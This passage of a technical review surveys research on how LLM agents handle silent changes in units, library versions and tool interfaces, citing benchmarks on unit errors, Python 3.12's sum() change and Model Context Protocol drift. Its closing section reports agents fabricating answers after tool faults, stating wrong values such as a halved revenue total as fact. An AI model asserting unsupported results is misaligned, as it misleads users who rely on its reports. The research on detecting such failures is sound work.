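Three recent studies measure whether language models keep track of units in the text they are given. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) rewrote the quantities in 1,000 word problems in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. Three versions of Qwen3.5 got at least 99.7% right, and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1%. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% on the original wording to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres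 each, it correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters", which a check on the answer's format would accept.

Nearly all of these errors came from two of the four problem types, so 69.9% is a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere. The model may also have done worse because it showed so little working. Its typical reply to the rewritten problems was 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 168 for the smallest Qwen model.

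Atta-Duncan also tried to detect errors by giving a model the same problem in three numerical forms and checking whether its answers disagreed. They disagreed in 122 of 1,200 comparisons, but only one disagreement pointed to a real error. The models made few mistakes on this set, so there were few to find. The method also can't reveal that a tool has changed its unit, because all three versions would start from the same misread number.

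In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In the altered version, one step switched units but stayed correct. For example, the total time for 8 days of jogging 30 minutes a day was written as 14,400 seconds. Average accuracy over 100 problems fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B dropped from 83% to 50% and GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 77%, the only two drops the paper marks as statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 100% to 98%.

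Some of that loss may come from how the answers were marked. The paper points out that a question such as "How long will it take?" doesn't specify a unit, so a model that gives the right duration in seconds can be marked wrong.

In radio engineering, dBm and dBW are both logarithmic scales of power, and confusing them changes the power by a factor of 1,000. In *WirelessBench*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,392 tasks on wireless networks and sorted the mistakes GPT-4o made without tools. Confusion of units or magnitudes accounted for 23% of them. Such errors almost disappeared in agents with tools, which included a unit converter and a way to run Python. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 23% is weak evidence about current models. The finding about tools is more useful, although the paper gives no exact rate for it.

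All three studies test unit handling with the units of the inputs stated in the text, and in none of them does a tool change its unit between calls. A model with a perfect score on all of them could still clear the crane at 12.5. Experiments that put wrong values into tool results are closer to that situation.

### Labels, types and dimensions

The easiest defence is to put the unit in the field's name, as in `wind_speed_mps`, but the name has to be precise. If a dataset changed from the survey foot to the international foot, a field called `easting_sft` would be visibly wrong, while one called `easting_ft` would still look correct.

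A stricter method makes the unit part of the number's type, so that the software converts mismatched quantities or refuses to combine them. The crane script might then read:

```
wind = Knots(service.read())
if wind < Knots(20): clear_crane()
```

If the service returned a typed value of 12.5 metres per second, the software could convert it to 24.3 knots and the crane would stay idle. But if the service returns a bare 12.5, the first line labels it as knots, and every later calculation uses the wrong unit consistently. The type confines the stale assumption to one line that a person can find and correct, but doesn't remove it. The Mars file had the same weakness because its unit was defined in a separate specification.

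Dimensional analysis checks that the two sides of an equation have the same combination of basic quantities such as mass, length and time. Impulse is mass times length divided by time, so the check would reject a plain force in its place. It would also reject an answer of 30 dBm where the correct answer is 30 dB, because the first is a power of one watt and the second is a ratio of 1,000. It would not have caught the Mars orbiter error, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimensions. Knots and metres per second also share dimensions, as do the two definitions of the foot. A service that changes its unit nearly always keeps measuring the same kind of quantity, so dimensional analysis on its own will rarely detect the change.

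### What a range check can catch

A program can use a plausibility range without any support from the service. Suppose true values always lie between L and U, and the program rejects anything outside that range. If a change of unit multiplies every number by k, the check is certain to catch it when k is greater than U/L, because even the smallest value, kL, is then above U. With a smaller k, some wrong values stay inside the range.

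For example, a network operator may know that its transmitters all run at 2 to 20 watts, so U/L is 10. If someone reads dBm as dBW, even the weakest transmitter appears to run at 2,000 watts, and the check rejects the reading. The table applies the same U/L to other mix-ups. It assumes that true values are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the share caught is log k / log(U/L), up to 100%.

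| Mix-up | Factor | Share of wrong values caught |
|---|---|---|
| dBm and dBW | 1,000 | 100% |
| Centimetres and metres | 100 | 100% |
| Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds | 4.45 | 65% |
| Knots and metres per second | 1.94 | 29% |
| Survey foot and international foot | 1.000002 | 0.00009% |

Narrowing the range barely helps an agent tell the U.S. survey foot from the international foot. To be certain of catching the error at an easting of 2,000,000 feet, the range could be no more than 4 feet wide, and an agent that knew the position that closely would have little need for the file. But the agent can check a single point this closely by looking up a survey mark whose coordinates it already has from an independent source.

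An agent also needs a source for the ranges. Tong and colleagues' scoring program flags an answer whose power of ten differs from that of the correct answer, but an agent at work has no correct answer to compare against. Taken literally, their rule would also flag 9.9 when the correct answer is 10.1, because the two numbers fall on either side of 10. A limit on the ratio between the two numbers would avoid this.

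Wind is hard to check because calm days bring L down to zero, so no single reading is certain to reveal the switch from knots. Averages vary less. If the harbour's monthly average has always been between 10 and 15 knots, U/L is 1.5, and the same winds in metres per second would average between 5.1 and 7.7, well below the usual range. The check would catch the change, but only after the crane had worked for up to a month on misread winds.

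## Software libraries that return different results for the same call

Agents also rely on software libraries, which are collections of functions that other people maintain and release in numbered versions. When an administrator installs a new version, the functions that an agent's script calls may change, even if nobody has edited the script since the agent wrote it last year.

A behavioural change in a software library is silent, because the function keeps its name and accepts the same arguments but returns a different result. Some other changes are easy to notice. For example, Python 3.12 dropped `distutils`, a module for packaging programs, so a script that imports it now stops with an error.

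Python's enumerations, which give names to fixed values, can produce different text after an upgrade. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check repairs after software upgrades, gives an example in which `Priority.HIGH` stands for 3. As text, it used to appear as `Priority.HIGH` and now appears as `3`. Suppose one script writes the priority of each support ticket to a log, and another counts the lines that contain `Priority.HIGH`. After the upgrade the count is zero, as if there were no high-priority tickets.

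*PEP 663* (Furman, 2021), a proposal to Python's developers, explains the reason for the change. Programmers often replace plain integers with such enumerations, and older code expects an integer converted to text to be a number. The change therefore fixes some programs and breaks others. The proposal's official status is "Rejected", but Python 3.12 behaves as it describes for these enumerations, so an agent that relied on the status would wrongly conclude that the change had not been made.

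### How sum() stopped matching the ledger

A change to Python's `sum()`, which adds up a list of numbers, is harder to spot. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and each addition can lose a little more to rounding. Up to version 3.11, Python added the numbers from left to right and ignored these losses. According to the release notes for version 3.12, `sum()` uses Neumaier summation for lists that contain floats (numbers with a fractional part). This method collects the rounding losses in a second variable and adds them back at the end.

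The effect is easiest to see with a very large number. *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, adds 1 twice to 9,007,199,254,740,992. Floats of this size can only hold even numbers, so the old method rounds the result of each addition from a number ending in 993 back to 992, and the total never changes. The new method records the 1 lost in each addition, adds the missing 2 at the end, and returns the correct total, ending in 994.

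The change affects everyday amounts too. Nexedi's *use math.fsum for the sum of numeric values* shows that the old `sum()` of ten entries of 0.1 was 0.9999999999999999. The new one is 1.0. If an agent's script saved the old total and now checks the new one for an exact match, it will report a mismatch even though nobody has changed the account.

A user called enzbus (2023) reported a case that is even closer to bookkeeping. The list holds 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.5, and the program then appends a balancing entry, the negative of their sum:

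```
entries.append(-sum(entries))
sum(entries) == 0
```

The second line is true on Python 3.11 and false on 3.12. On both versions the five amounts add up to 0.29999999999999993, so the balancing entry is the same. The old method subtracts this number from itself and returns zero. The new method, which is more accurate, also gets zero from the subtraction, but it has stored a rounding error of about 0.00000000000000003 from the fifth addition. It returns that error instead of zero, so a ledger that balances fails the check.

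An error this small doesn't matter for most purposes, but it does when a program tests for exact equality or compares a total with a threshold. Ten shares of 0.1, for example, now add up to 1.0 and previously did not. Developers of the storage system OpenStack Swift found the change when their tests failed on Python 3.12. OpenDev's *Fix float expectations for py312* changes one test to expect 0.6666666666666667 on older versions and 0.6666666666666666 on newer ones, and cites the release note as the probable explanation.

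If the ledger's totals must match the stored ones, the script can add the entries one at a time in a loop, which still gives the old result. If the totals must be exact, the script should count in whole cents or use Python's decimal type. An agent can't tell from the error or the function's documentation which of these the owner wants.

### Why a model writes for the wrong version

Models learn from code written for many versions of a library, and their training doesn't separate the versions. People have also had more time to write examples for old versions. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a test with a new command-line tool for starting SharePoint projects. The agent instead used the older tool, which has years of tutorials. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, the agent treated the instruction as imprecise and still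 chose the old one. Microsoft doesn't report how many runs it made, so the test doesn't show how often this happens.

Training models only on the latest version of a library would not solve the problem, because many projects deliberately stay on an old one. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need, and found that many projects fix a library at a version several years old. Code in such a project has to work with that version.

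Their benchmark contains about 125,000 questions on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Models had to complete a call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall a function's signature (its parameters and their default values). A function counted as stable if its signature was the same in every version covered, and as evolving if the signature changed or the function appeared or disappeared. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. Scores on evolving functions fell as the versions got newer, but scores on stable functions hardly changed. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family scored higher overall than smaller ones, but their scores declined at the same rate.

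In the code-completion task, giving the models a description of the wanted function without its name raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This is weak evidence about versions, since a description also helps a model work out which function the code needs. Adding the version number to that description changed the models' answers but made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

Cipollone and colleagues turned off tools and extended reasoning for these tests. When they repeated the PyTorch questions on three models with reasoning turned on, scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate towards newer versions. They argue that tools might not help either, because an agent looks up documentation only when it suspects it is wrong, and an outdated call that still runs gives it no sign of a mistake.

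The benchmark compares names and parameters without running the code. `sum()` has the same signature in Python 3.11 and 3.12, so a function that changed as `sum()` did would count as stable. The gap between the two groups therefore measures how well models handle changed signatures, but not changed results.

For *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) wrote 328 problems based on documented changes in 26 Python libraries. They told each model which library version to use, then ran its program on that version to test it. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The larger commercial models passed 48 to 51% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best without any help, passed 55.2%. With library documentation in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, passing 59.4%. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones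 may well do better.

Many of the failures produced visible errors. For example, on a problem for version 3.0 of Flask, a library for building websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an interface that this version had removed, and the program stopped. Changes in what a function does were among the rarest kinds of change in the set, and models did best on them, with success rates of 55 to 65%.

Misra and colleagues also let models see the result of one test and correct their programs. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate from 50.0% to 79.3% on the visible test, but only from 44.2% to 68.0% on the hidden tests. The gap grew for every model, and some corrected programs passed the visible test but were still wrong.

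### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

An agent given the current documentation may still follow what it remembers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 270 changes in eight Python libraries. All the changes came in versions released after December 2023, and all 11 models had earlier knowledge cutoffs. Each model had to write an example that used the changed function.

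When given only a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it in 74.6% of cases, and 42.6% of those attempts ran. When they also had the full documentation, they tried in 92.9% of cases, and 66.4% of those attempts ran. Functions whose parameters or return type had changed were the hardest, and only 58.2% of the attempts on them ran even with documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with the models' memory than an entirely new function does.

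Some models did worse with documentation. On these modified functions, the share of GPT-4o mini's attempts that ran fell from 77.7% with the description alone to 70.2% with the documentation, and CodeLlama-13B's fell from 41.9% to 14.3%. Telling models to reason first and then check their program against the documentation raised the overall share that ran to about 74%. When a model still ignored the update, 16.4% of the programs used only the old function.

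The models in this study are small or old by current standards, so the percentages probably understate what a new model can do. But the measure of success is generous, since any program that ran counted as a success whether or not its result was right. A script that used the new `sum()` would have passed even if its total no longer matched the ledger.

### What a release check lets through

Chen and colleagues measured how often a faulty repair would pass the check that a team runs before deploying it. Their 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes in Python (3.9 to 3.12), the database program SQLite (3.51 to 3.54) and Node.js (20 to 24), which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Seven tasks were controls that the upgrade did not affect. Of the rest, 34 involved an explicit error, 25 involved a silent change and 7 had no safe repair.

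Each task had a requirement, an old program that met it on the old version, and a menu of code fragments for building a replacement. Because the menus were limited, the researchers could run every possible replacement and find all the wrong ones. They judged each program on hidden inputs by comparing its output with the old program's output on the old version. The release check used only other inputs and tested whether the program's output met the requirement.

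With typical inputs, the check released 41.0% of the wrong programs. When the researchers added one edge input, which they wrote from the release note to exercise the documented change, the share fell to 6.5%. The check wrongly blocked about 1% of correct programs in both cases. On 15 changes the researchers had added since first seeing the effect in an earlier study, the share fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

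The `sum()` change was one of the tasks. Even the unrepaired old program passed the check on the new version with typical inputs, and it failed only when the edge input was added. The enumeration change was easier because the old program already failed on a typical input.

The table shows results from later stages of the study, when the researchers enlarged the menu, added programs designed to be hard to catch, and finally let models write whole programs. The shares are averages over tasks or groups of related tasks.

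| Wrong programs tested | Released on typical inputs | Released with the edge input added |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first menu | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Silent changes only, first menu | 57.1% | 8.0% |
| All on a larger menu | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| All on a menu with hard distractors | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Hard distractors alone | 99.0% | 16.8% |
| Written by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Written by qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
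| Written by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The results in the first four rows depend on which wrong programs were in the set. When the researchers enlarged the set, most of the new wrong programs failed on ordinary inputs, and the share released on typical inputs fell from 41.0% to 27.8%. But the number of wrong programs that passed grew from 113 to 445. The 41% figure applies only to the original set and gives teams no reason to expect the same rate in their own work.

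The hard distractors were 233 extra fragments that gave the old output on typical inputs, so the check on those inputs was bound to miss nearly all of them. The edge input caught most, but 31 of the 297 wrong programs built this way still passed. An edge input tests only one point, so a program that sets a limit slightly too high, for example, can be right there and wrong nearby. Models rarely chose these programs, and across the four models tested, the check released one of them 12 times on typical inputs and 3 times with the edge input.

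When models wrote whole programs, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made few mistakes, but they were hard to catch. Of its 208 programs, 23 ran normally on the typical input but were wrong, and the edge input reduced the share of these that were released from 71.3% to 48.1%. This estimate is rough because the 23 programs came from just nine groups of tasks. Across all attempts, the rate of wrong releases fell from 8.2% to 5.8% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 12.0% to 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b, a weaker model that made more mistakes that were easier to catch. With the edge input, the check therefore released wrong programs more often for the stronger model than for the weaker one. If this holds for other strong models, one edge input will be less useful for them than the headline result suggests.

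### Who can write the edge input

The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs, so the two might resemble each other too closely. To test this, they gave GPT-5.6-luna the release note, the requirement and a typical input, but not the program or the hidden inputs. Using up to three of its inputs per task lowered the share of wrong programs released on the first menu to 7.0%, almost as low as with the researchers' own edge input. Two smaller models did worse at this on the menu with hard distractors. One wrote inputs that blocked too many correct programs, and the other often failed to produce usable inputs.

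The model's inputs also caught different mistakes from the researchers' inputs. Only 10 of the 297 hard wrong programs passed both sets. But when the model could discard inputs for which it judged that the old output no longer applied, it tended to discard the ones that exposed the change, and the share of wrong programs released rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

Tests that a model wrote to check its own repairs were less reliable. In the whole-program stage, each model also predicted the correct output for a few inputs it chose. These predictions were often wrong, and the resulting tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Running the old program on the old library version avoids this problem because nobody has to predict the output.

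Chen and colleagues report several weaknesses in their study. An AI audit objected to 34 of the 73 definitions of a correct result, most often because they seemed stricter than the requirement. Three people, including the paper's first author, later reviewed only the strictness objections in a sample of 40 definitions and upheld none of the 11 they found there, but nobody has reviewed the rest by hand. The study also fell short of the standard for strong evidence that they had set in advance, tested no web services and used no flagship model to write repairs or tests. The large drop from adding an edge input is still convincing, since it appeared on every menu and with all three openly available models. The evidence is weakest on how well the method works for the most capable models.

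### What the release note contributes

A test can reveal a behavioural change only if the old and new versions return different results for its input. If they differ on a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the change is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 20 tests miss the change 82% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. Testers can use a release note to narrow down which inputs to try.

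According to the note, the change to `sum()` affects floats, or a mix of floats and integers. A test that adds whole numbers of cents therefore can't detect the change, however many entries it has. Neither can a test that adds 0.5 and 0.25, because a computer stores both exactly and adds them without error. Adding ten entries of 0.1 does show the difference. The note doesn't list which sums change, so whoever writes the test, a person or a model, has to work out which numbers to use from the words "improve accuracy".

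The release note may matter less for writing the repair than for checking it. With all release-note text removed from the prompt, GPT-5.6-luna's first attempt was correct in 37 of 45 Python tasks, the same number as with the text. The requirement and the old program were often enough to work out a replacement. The smaller Qwen3-8B needed the note more, and its number of correct first attempts fell from 24 to 19 without it.

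An agent that upgrades a library can read the notes for every version between the old one and the new one, pick out the functions its program calls, write a few inputs that test each change, and then run the old program on the old version to get the expected outputs. The agent should read the notes for small releases too. By convention, developers use a small increase in the version number only when nothing will break, but Cipollone and colleagues caution that developers do not always follow this convention.

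### When there is no note

Some changes are missing from the release notes when users encounter them. *str() and repr() of enum different in Python 3.11* (Dutcho, October 2021) reported that enumerations had begun to print differently in a test release. The draft release notes did not mention enumerations, so an agent that relied on the notes would have had no reason to test for the change.

The remaining option is to run the old and new versions side by side. An administrator can usually install both on one machine, in separate environments, and run the same program on the same inputs in each. Any difference in the output may reflect a change in the library's behaviour, documented or not. Running a month of real ledgers through both versions would expose the `sum()` change in every account where the rounding affects the total.

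Comparing only the final output shows that something changed but may not show where. Chen and colleagues describe two tools that compare individual library calls. Gilesi records the calls a program makes to a library during its tests, and their results, then compares the records between versions. BBCFixer starts from a test that fails after an upgrade, runs it on both versions, and ranks the calls whose results differ. For the ledger, either tool should point to `sum()`, even though the mismatch appears only later, in the line that compares the totals.

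Some programs give different output each time they run, even when the version hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues compared 3,241 runs on an ordinary machine with the same runs in an isolated environment, and 43 outputs differed. All 43 came from four tasks whose output naturally varies, for example because it includes the name of a temporary folder or the result of an unseeded shuffle. Before comparing an old version with a new one, an agent can filter out much of this variation by running the old version twice and ignoring whatever differs between those two runs.

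Small numerical differences call for more judgement. A comparison that ignores differences below a tenth of a cent will miss the `sum()` change. That is reasonable for a payment, but it would hide the cause of the failed equality check. When a difference is real, the comparison doesn't show which version is right. The old total matches the records and the new one is more accurate, so someone has to check the requirement to decide between them.

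Running two versions also requires good inputs. In an earlier study by the same team, which used one typical input per task, checking only that the program ran and produced output in the right form let through 80% of wrong repairs. Comparison with the old version's output let through 36%, as did testing the output against the requirement. Side-by-side runs work better with a large store of past inputs, which is more likely to include rare cases, but they can still miss a change that affects only inputs the program has never received.

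The method needs a working copy of the old version. Anyone who wants to rerun last year's ledger can still get Python 3.11, but the owner of a web service can replace the old version for every user at once.

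## Web services and tool interfaces that change after deployment

In spring 2025 YouTube changed how it counts views of Shorts, its short videos. It now counts a view whenever a Short starts to play or replay, however briefly anyone watches. Google told programmers that the `viewCount` field would switch to the new count by 31 March, but only for Shorts. The field kept its name. An agent that reports a channel's growth every month could have found a jump in April even if no more people were watching.

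Unlike an installed library, a web service runs on the provider's computers, so its users can't keep the old version and run it beside the new one. They can only compare today's replies with replies they saved earlier, and if the reply is a number that changes every day, even that comparison may not show whether the service itself has changed.

A provider can lessen this problem by running several versions at once. Google did this with YouTube's bulk reports. It raised the version of every report that includes views, for example from `a2` to `a3`, added a column called `engaged_views`, and kept older versions available for a time. The version is part of a report's name, so a program has to request the new one. This made the change visible in the bulk reports, although Google made the same change silently in another interface.

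### One call with two effects

A provider's change doesn't always reach everyone at once, and the transition has its own risks. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines software that lets agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A call to `create_repository` that gave only a name requested a public repository in version 1.3.0 but requests a private one in version 1.4.0.

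An agent that has read the description for version 1.4.0 can correctly omit the privacy setting when it wants a private repository. If the call reaches a machine still running 1.3.0, the repository is public. This can happen because providers often replace their machines a few at a time, and sometimes return to the old version after a problem. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies behind a program that distributed calls at random. Whenever a call written for the new version reached an old copy, it was treated as a request for a public repository. The call contains the tool's name and arguments but not the version it was written for, so the old copy had no basis for rejecting it.

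Setting `private: true` in the call created a private repository on both versions. Agents can protect themselves from changed defaults by stating every setting that matters, but this doesn't help when the change is in the reply.

Comparing tool descriptions would have revealed the GitHub change, but not all the other changes Kim and Kang found. DBHub, which connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode. Version 0.22.2 let a certain call alter the database in that mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects the call, although the relevant description is the same in both versions.

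Tools offered through the Model Context Protocol change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers that provide such tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The paper also reports weekly tests of remotely hosted servers over three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

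Dead servers are easy to notice, and most of the tool changes were visible in the tool list. There is no comparable figure for silent changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions in a public registry of these servers. The registry keeps each version's description, package names and web addresses, but it doesn't version the tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what a tool does.

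### Notice from the provider

The clearest form of notice is a version that users name in each request, often by its date. The provider can then keep the old behaviour for programs that name the old version. The Model Context Protocol identifies its versions by date. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now carries the protocol version it uses, and a mismatch produces an error. The project also promises to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it.

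These rules cover only the form of the messages. If the weather company from the crane example switched its tool from knots to metres per second, requests to that tool would carry the same protocol date, 2026-07-28, before and after the switch.

Ordinary web services can put a notice in the headers, the lines of information that accompany a reply. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a header that gives the date on which a resource becomes deprecated. The date is a count of seconds since the start of 1970, so `Deprecation: @1688169599` stands for the last second of June 2023. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines an older header that gives the time at which an address is likely to stop responding, which is a failure that an agent can notice.

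Neither header is well suited to announcing a change of unit. Dalal and Wilde specify that a Deprecation header is not meant to signal a change in what a resource means or does, and that users can go on using the resource as before. But they also warn that developers must no longer assume the behaviour will stay the same once the deprecation date has passed. A provider may also attach the header only to the service's home page, even when it applies to the whole service, so a program that never requests that page won't receive it.

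Few providers seem to use the Sunset header. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues web services, found only six providers that declare it in a set of 787 published specification files. Others may send it without declaring it.

Even when a provider sends a header, the model may not receive it. Dalal and Wilde expect a developer to notice the header and look up the documentation, but an agent's model can read it only if the tool's code copies it into the result.

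An agent may also miss the protocol's message that a tool list has changed. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires the agent's software to request these messages and forbids servers from sending them otherwise. The July 2026 revision also ended redelivery of messages interrupted by a broken connection.

After receiving the message, the software still has to fetch the new list. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Cursor's command-line program and Anthropic's Claude Code both ignored the message and kept the old list until the session restarted. Someone pointed out in reply that the standard implied a new fetch but did not explicitly require one. The thread is about the November 2025 version of the protocol, and the companies may have fixed their programs since.

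A server's notice that a tool has changed can also arrive too late, after the model has written its call. In one of Kim and Kang's experiments, GPT-5.6-sol left the recipient out of a call because the tool's description gave a suitable default. While the call waited for permission, the default changed and the server announced a new tool list. The agent's software kept the call as written, and all 12 calls held this way went to the new default recipient.

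### Renamed parameters and look-alike tools

Software can catch changes that make an agent's call invalid, even when nobody announces them. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed tool parameters, put outdated examples with the old names in the tool descriptions, and added distractor tools whose descriptions resembled that of the right one. They did not change what each tool did.

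They then added a validator, ordinary code that checks whether a call names an available tool and supplies the required fields in the right structure. When a call fails, the model receives the list of errors and can try once to repair it. If the call names no tool, the model must first choose an available one. In the crane example, the weather company might rename the parameter `harbour` to `port_name`. If the model still wrote `harbour`, the validator would report that `port_name` is missing, and the model could correct the call.

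On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the repair raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on the changed interfaces from 0.580 to 0.805. The interface changes had broken 45 calls that the model previously got right, and the repair fixed 33 of them without breaking any correct call. It also fixed 12 calls that had been wrong before the change, so the gain slightly overstates how much of the lost accuracy the repair recovered.

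Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the error list. In separate runs that started from an accuracy of 0.590, a plain second attempt raised it to only 0.610, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools raised it to 0.625. The full method reached 0.795.

The repair's benefit depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout's score rose only from 0.635 to 0.665, largely because the model often failed to name any tool even on the second attempt. GPT-4o-mini's score had fallen only from 0.865 to 0.840, and the repair raised it to 0.860. On a second benchmark, where the researchers tested each kind of change separately, the distractor tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 4.7 points, the outdated examples by 1.3 and the renamed parameters by 0.7.

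These results provide little evidence about silent change, because the researchers kept the tools' meanings fixed. All 45 broken calls on the first benchmark, and 20 of 22 on the second, were invalid or incomplete in a way the validator could detect. If the wind tool switches to metres per second, the agent's call is still valid, so the validator reports no error and the repair never starts.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their changes with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services many programs use, to check whether the changes were realistic. Six entries matched directly, three were close, and two were larger restructurings. Eleven entries are too few to show how often providers change what a field means.

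If a service renames a parameter but doesn't reject the old name, an agent that still uses the old name may get a wrong result with no error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that 11 of 15 public research services returned a normal-looking wrong result for at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter. Checking the call against a correct, current schema before sending it would catch a misnamed filter.

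Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They had a model rewrite 123 real servers over several rounds, adding tools, parameters and longer descriptions while keeping the original functions. Agents then attempted 201 tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

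One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the ticket tool's original description, the agent searched by city name and got all the trains. The new description mentioned another tool for looking up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the trains that used other stations, with no error at any step.

Each run began with the current descriptions, so these agents had no outdated assumptions to correct. They did worse because the new set of tools was larger or its descriptions misled them. Liu and colleagues also report drops on 50 historical versions of real servers, for example 12.3% for GPT-5.4, but this compares newer servers with older ones, which may have lacked tools that the tasks needed.

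### Whether agents notice a wrong result

When a unit changes silently, the first sign of trouble is in the result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice results that look normal but are wrong. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. In most trials, the software around the tools caused a single fault and then worked normally again. Six models completed 1,920 trials. The analysis excludes 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

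Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Without knowing whether there had been a fault, another model read each result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

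Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, and the rates for the three kinds of error were within one percentage point of each other. When the call returned a plausible wrong value, they reported a problem in 58.8% of trials. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly, so the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed wrong values. If agents raise unrelated alarms just as often when a value is wrong, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values, since 0.268 + 0.732 × 0.437 is about 0.588.

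These figures are approximate because the judging model agreed with a human on 85.9% of the trials that both had coded, and an agent that noticed an error but did not mention it was counted as having missed it. Such errors are still much too small to explain the gap between loud and quiet faults.

Mistaking metres per second for knots underestimates the wind by about 49%, which is within the range of Kraishan's altered numbers. But an agent would probably notice a change of unit less often than those alterations. Some of the altered values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, contradicted other information, and the fault occurred only once. After a change of unit, all the readings are wrong by the same factor and agree with one another.

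### Reasoning, recovery and a request to check

The six models comprised one pair each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with one model in each pair reasoning at length before answering and the other not. Overall, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in noticing, of 16.6 points. The Claude result depended on the statistical method, and the DeepSeek difference could be chance. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning, but these results don't support choosing a reasoning model as a safeguard.

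Kraishan counted a task as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate after a wrong value was 60.4%, which is within that variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Reasoning made no measurable difference.

The recovery rate after a wrong value can overstate how well agents recover, because it is based only on the state of the environment, not on what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a false account balance and reports it to the user counts as having recovered, since the account itself is unchanged.

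In a further set of trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction had no visible effect on how often they treated a wrong value as a problem, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. *Tools Fail* (2024), an earlier study of a deliberately broken calculator, had found that a short warning helped. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the earlier models judged one output on request, while these agents had to notice an error in the middle of other work.

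### Fabrication after a tool fault

An agent that misses a fault may state a wrong answer as fact. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured this with real files, databases and a local web server. Their 30 tasks had known answers, and each offered another route to the answer if one tool failed. Four models completed 2,100 runs with planned faults. Of these runs, 45.6% ended with the right answer, 37.1% with an honest report of failure or no result, and 17.3% with a fabrication, defined as a wrong or unsupported value that the agent asserts as fact. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%.

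The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication, but when it returned incomplete data that looked normal, 38.3% did. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault could not degrade the result.

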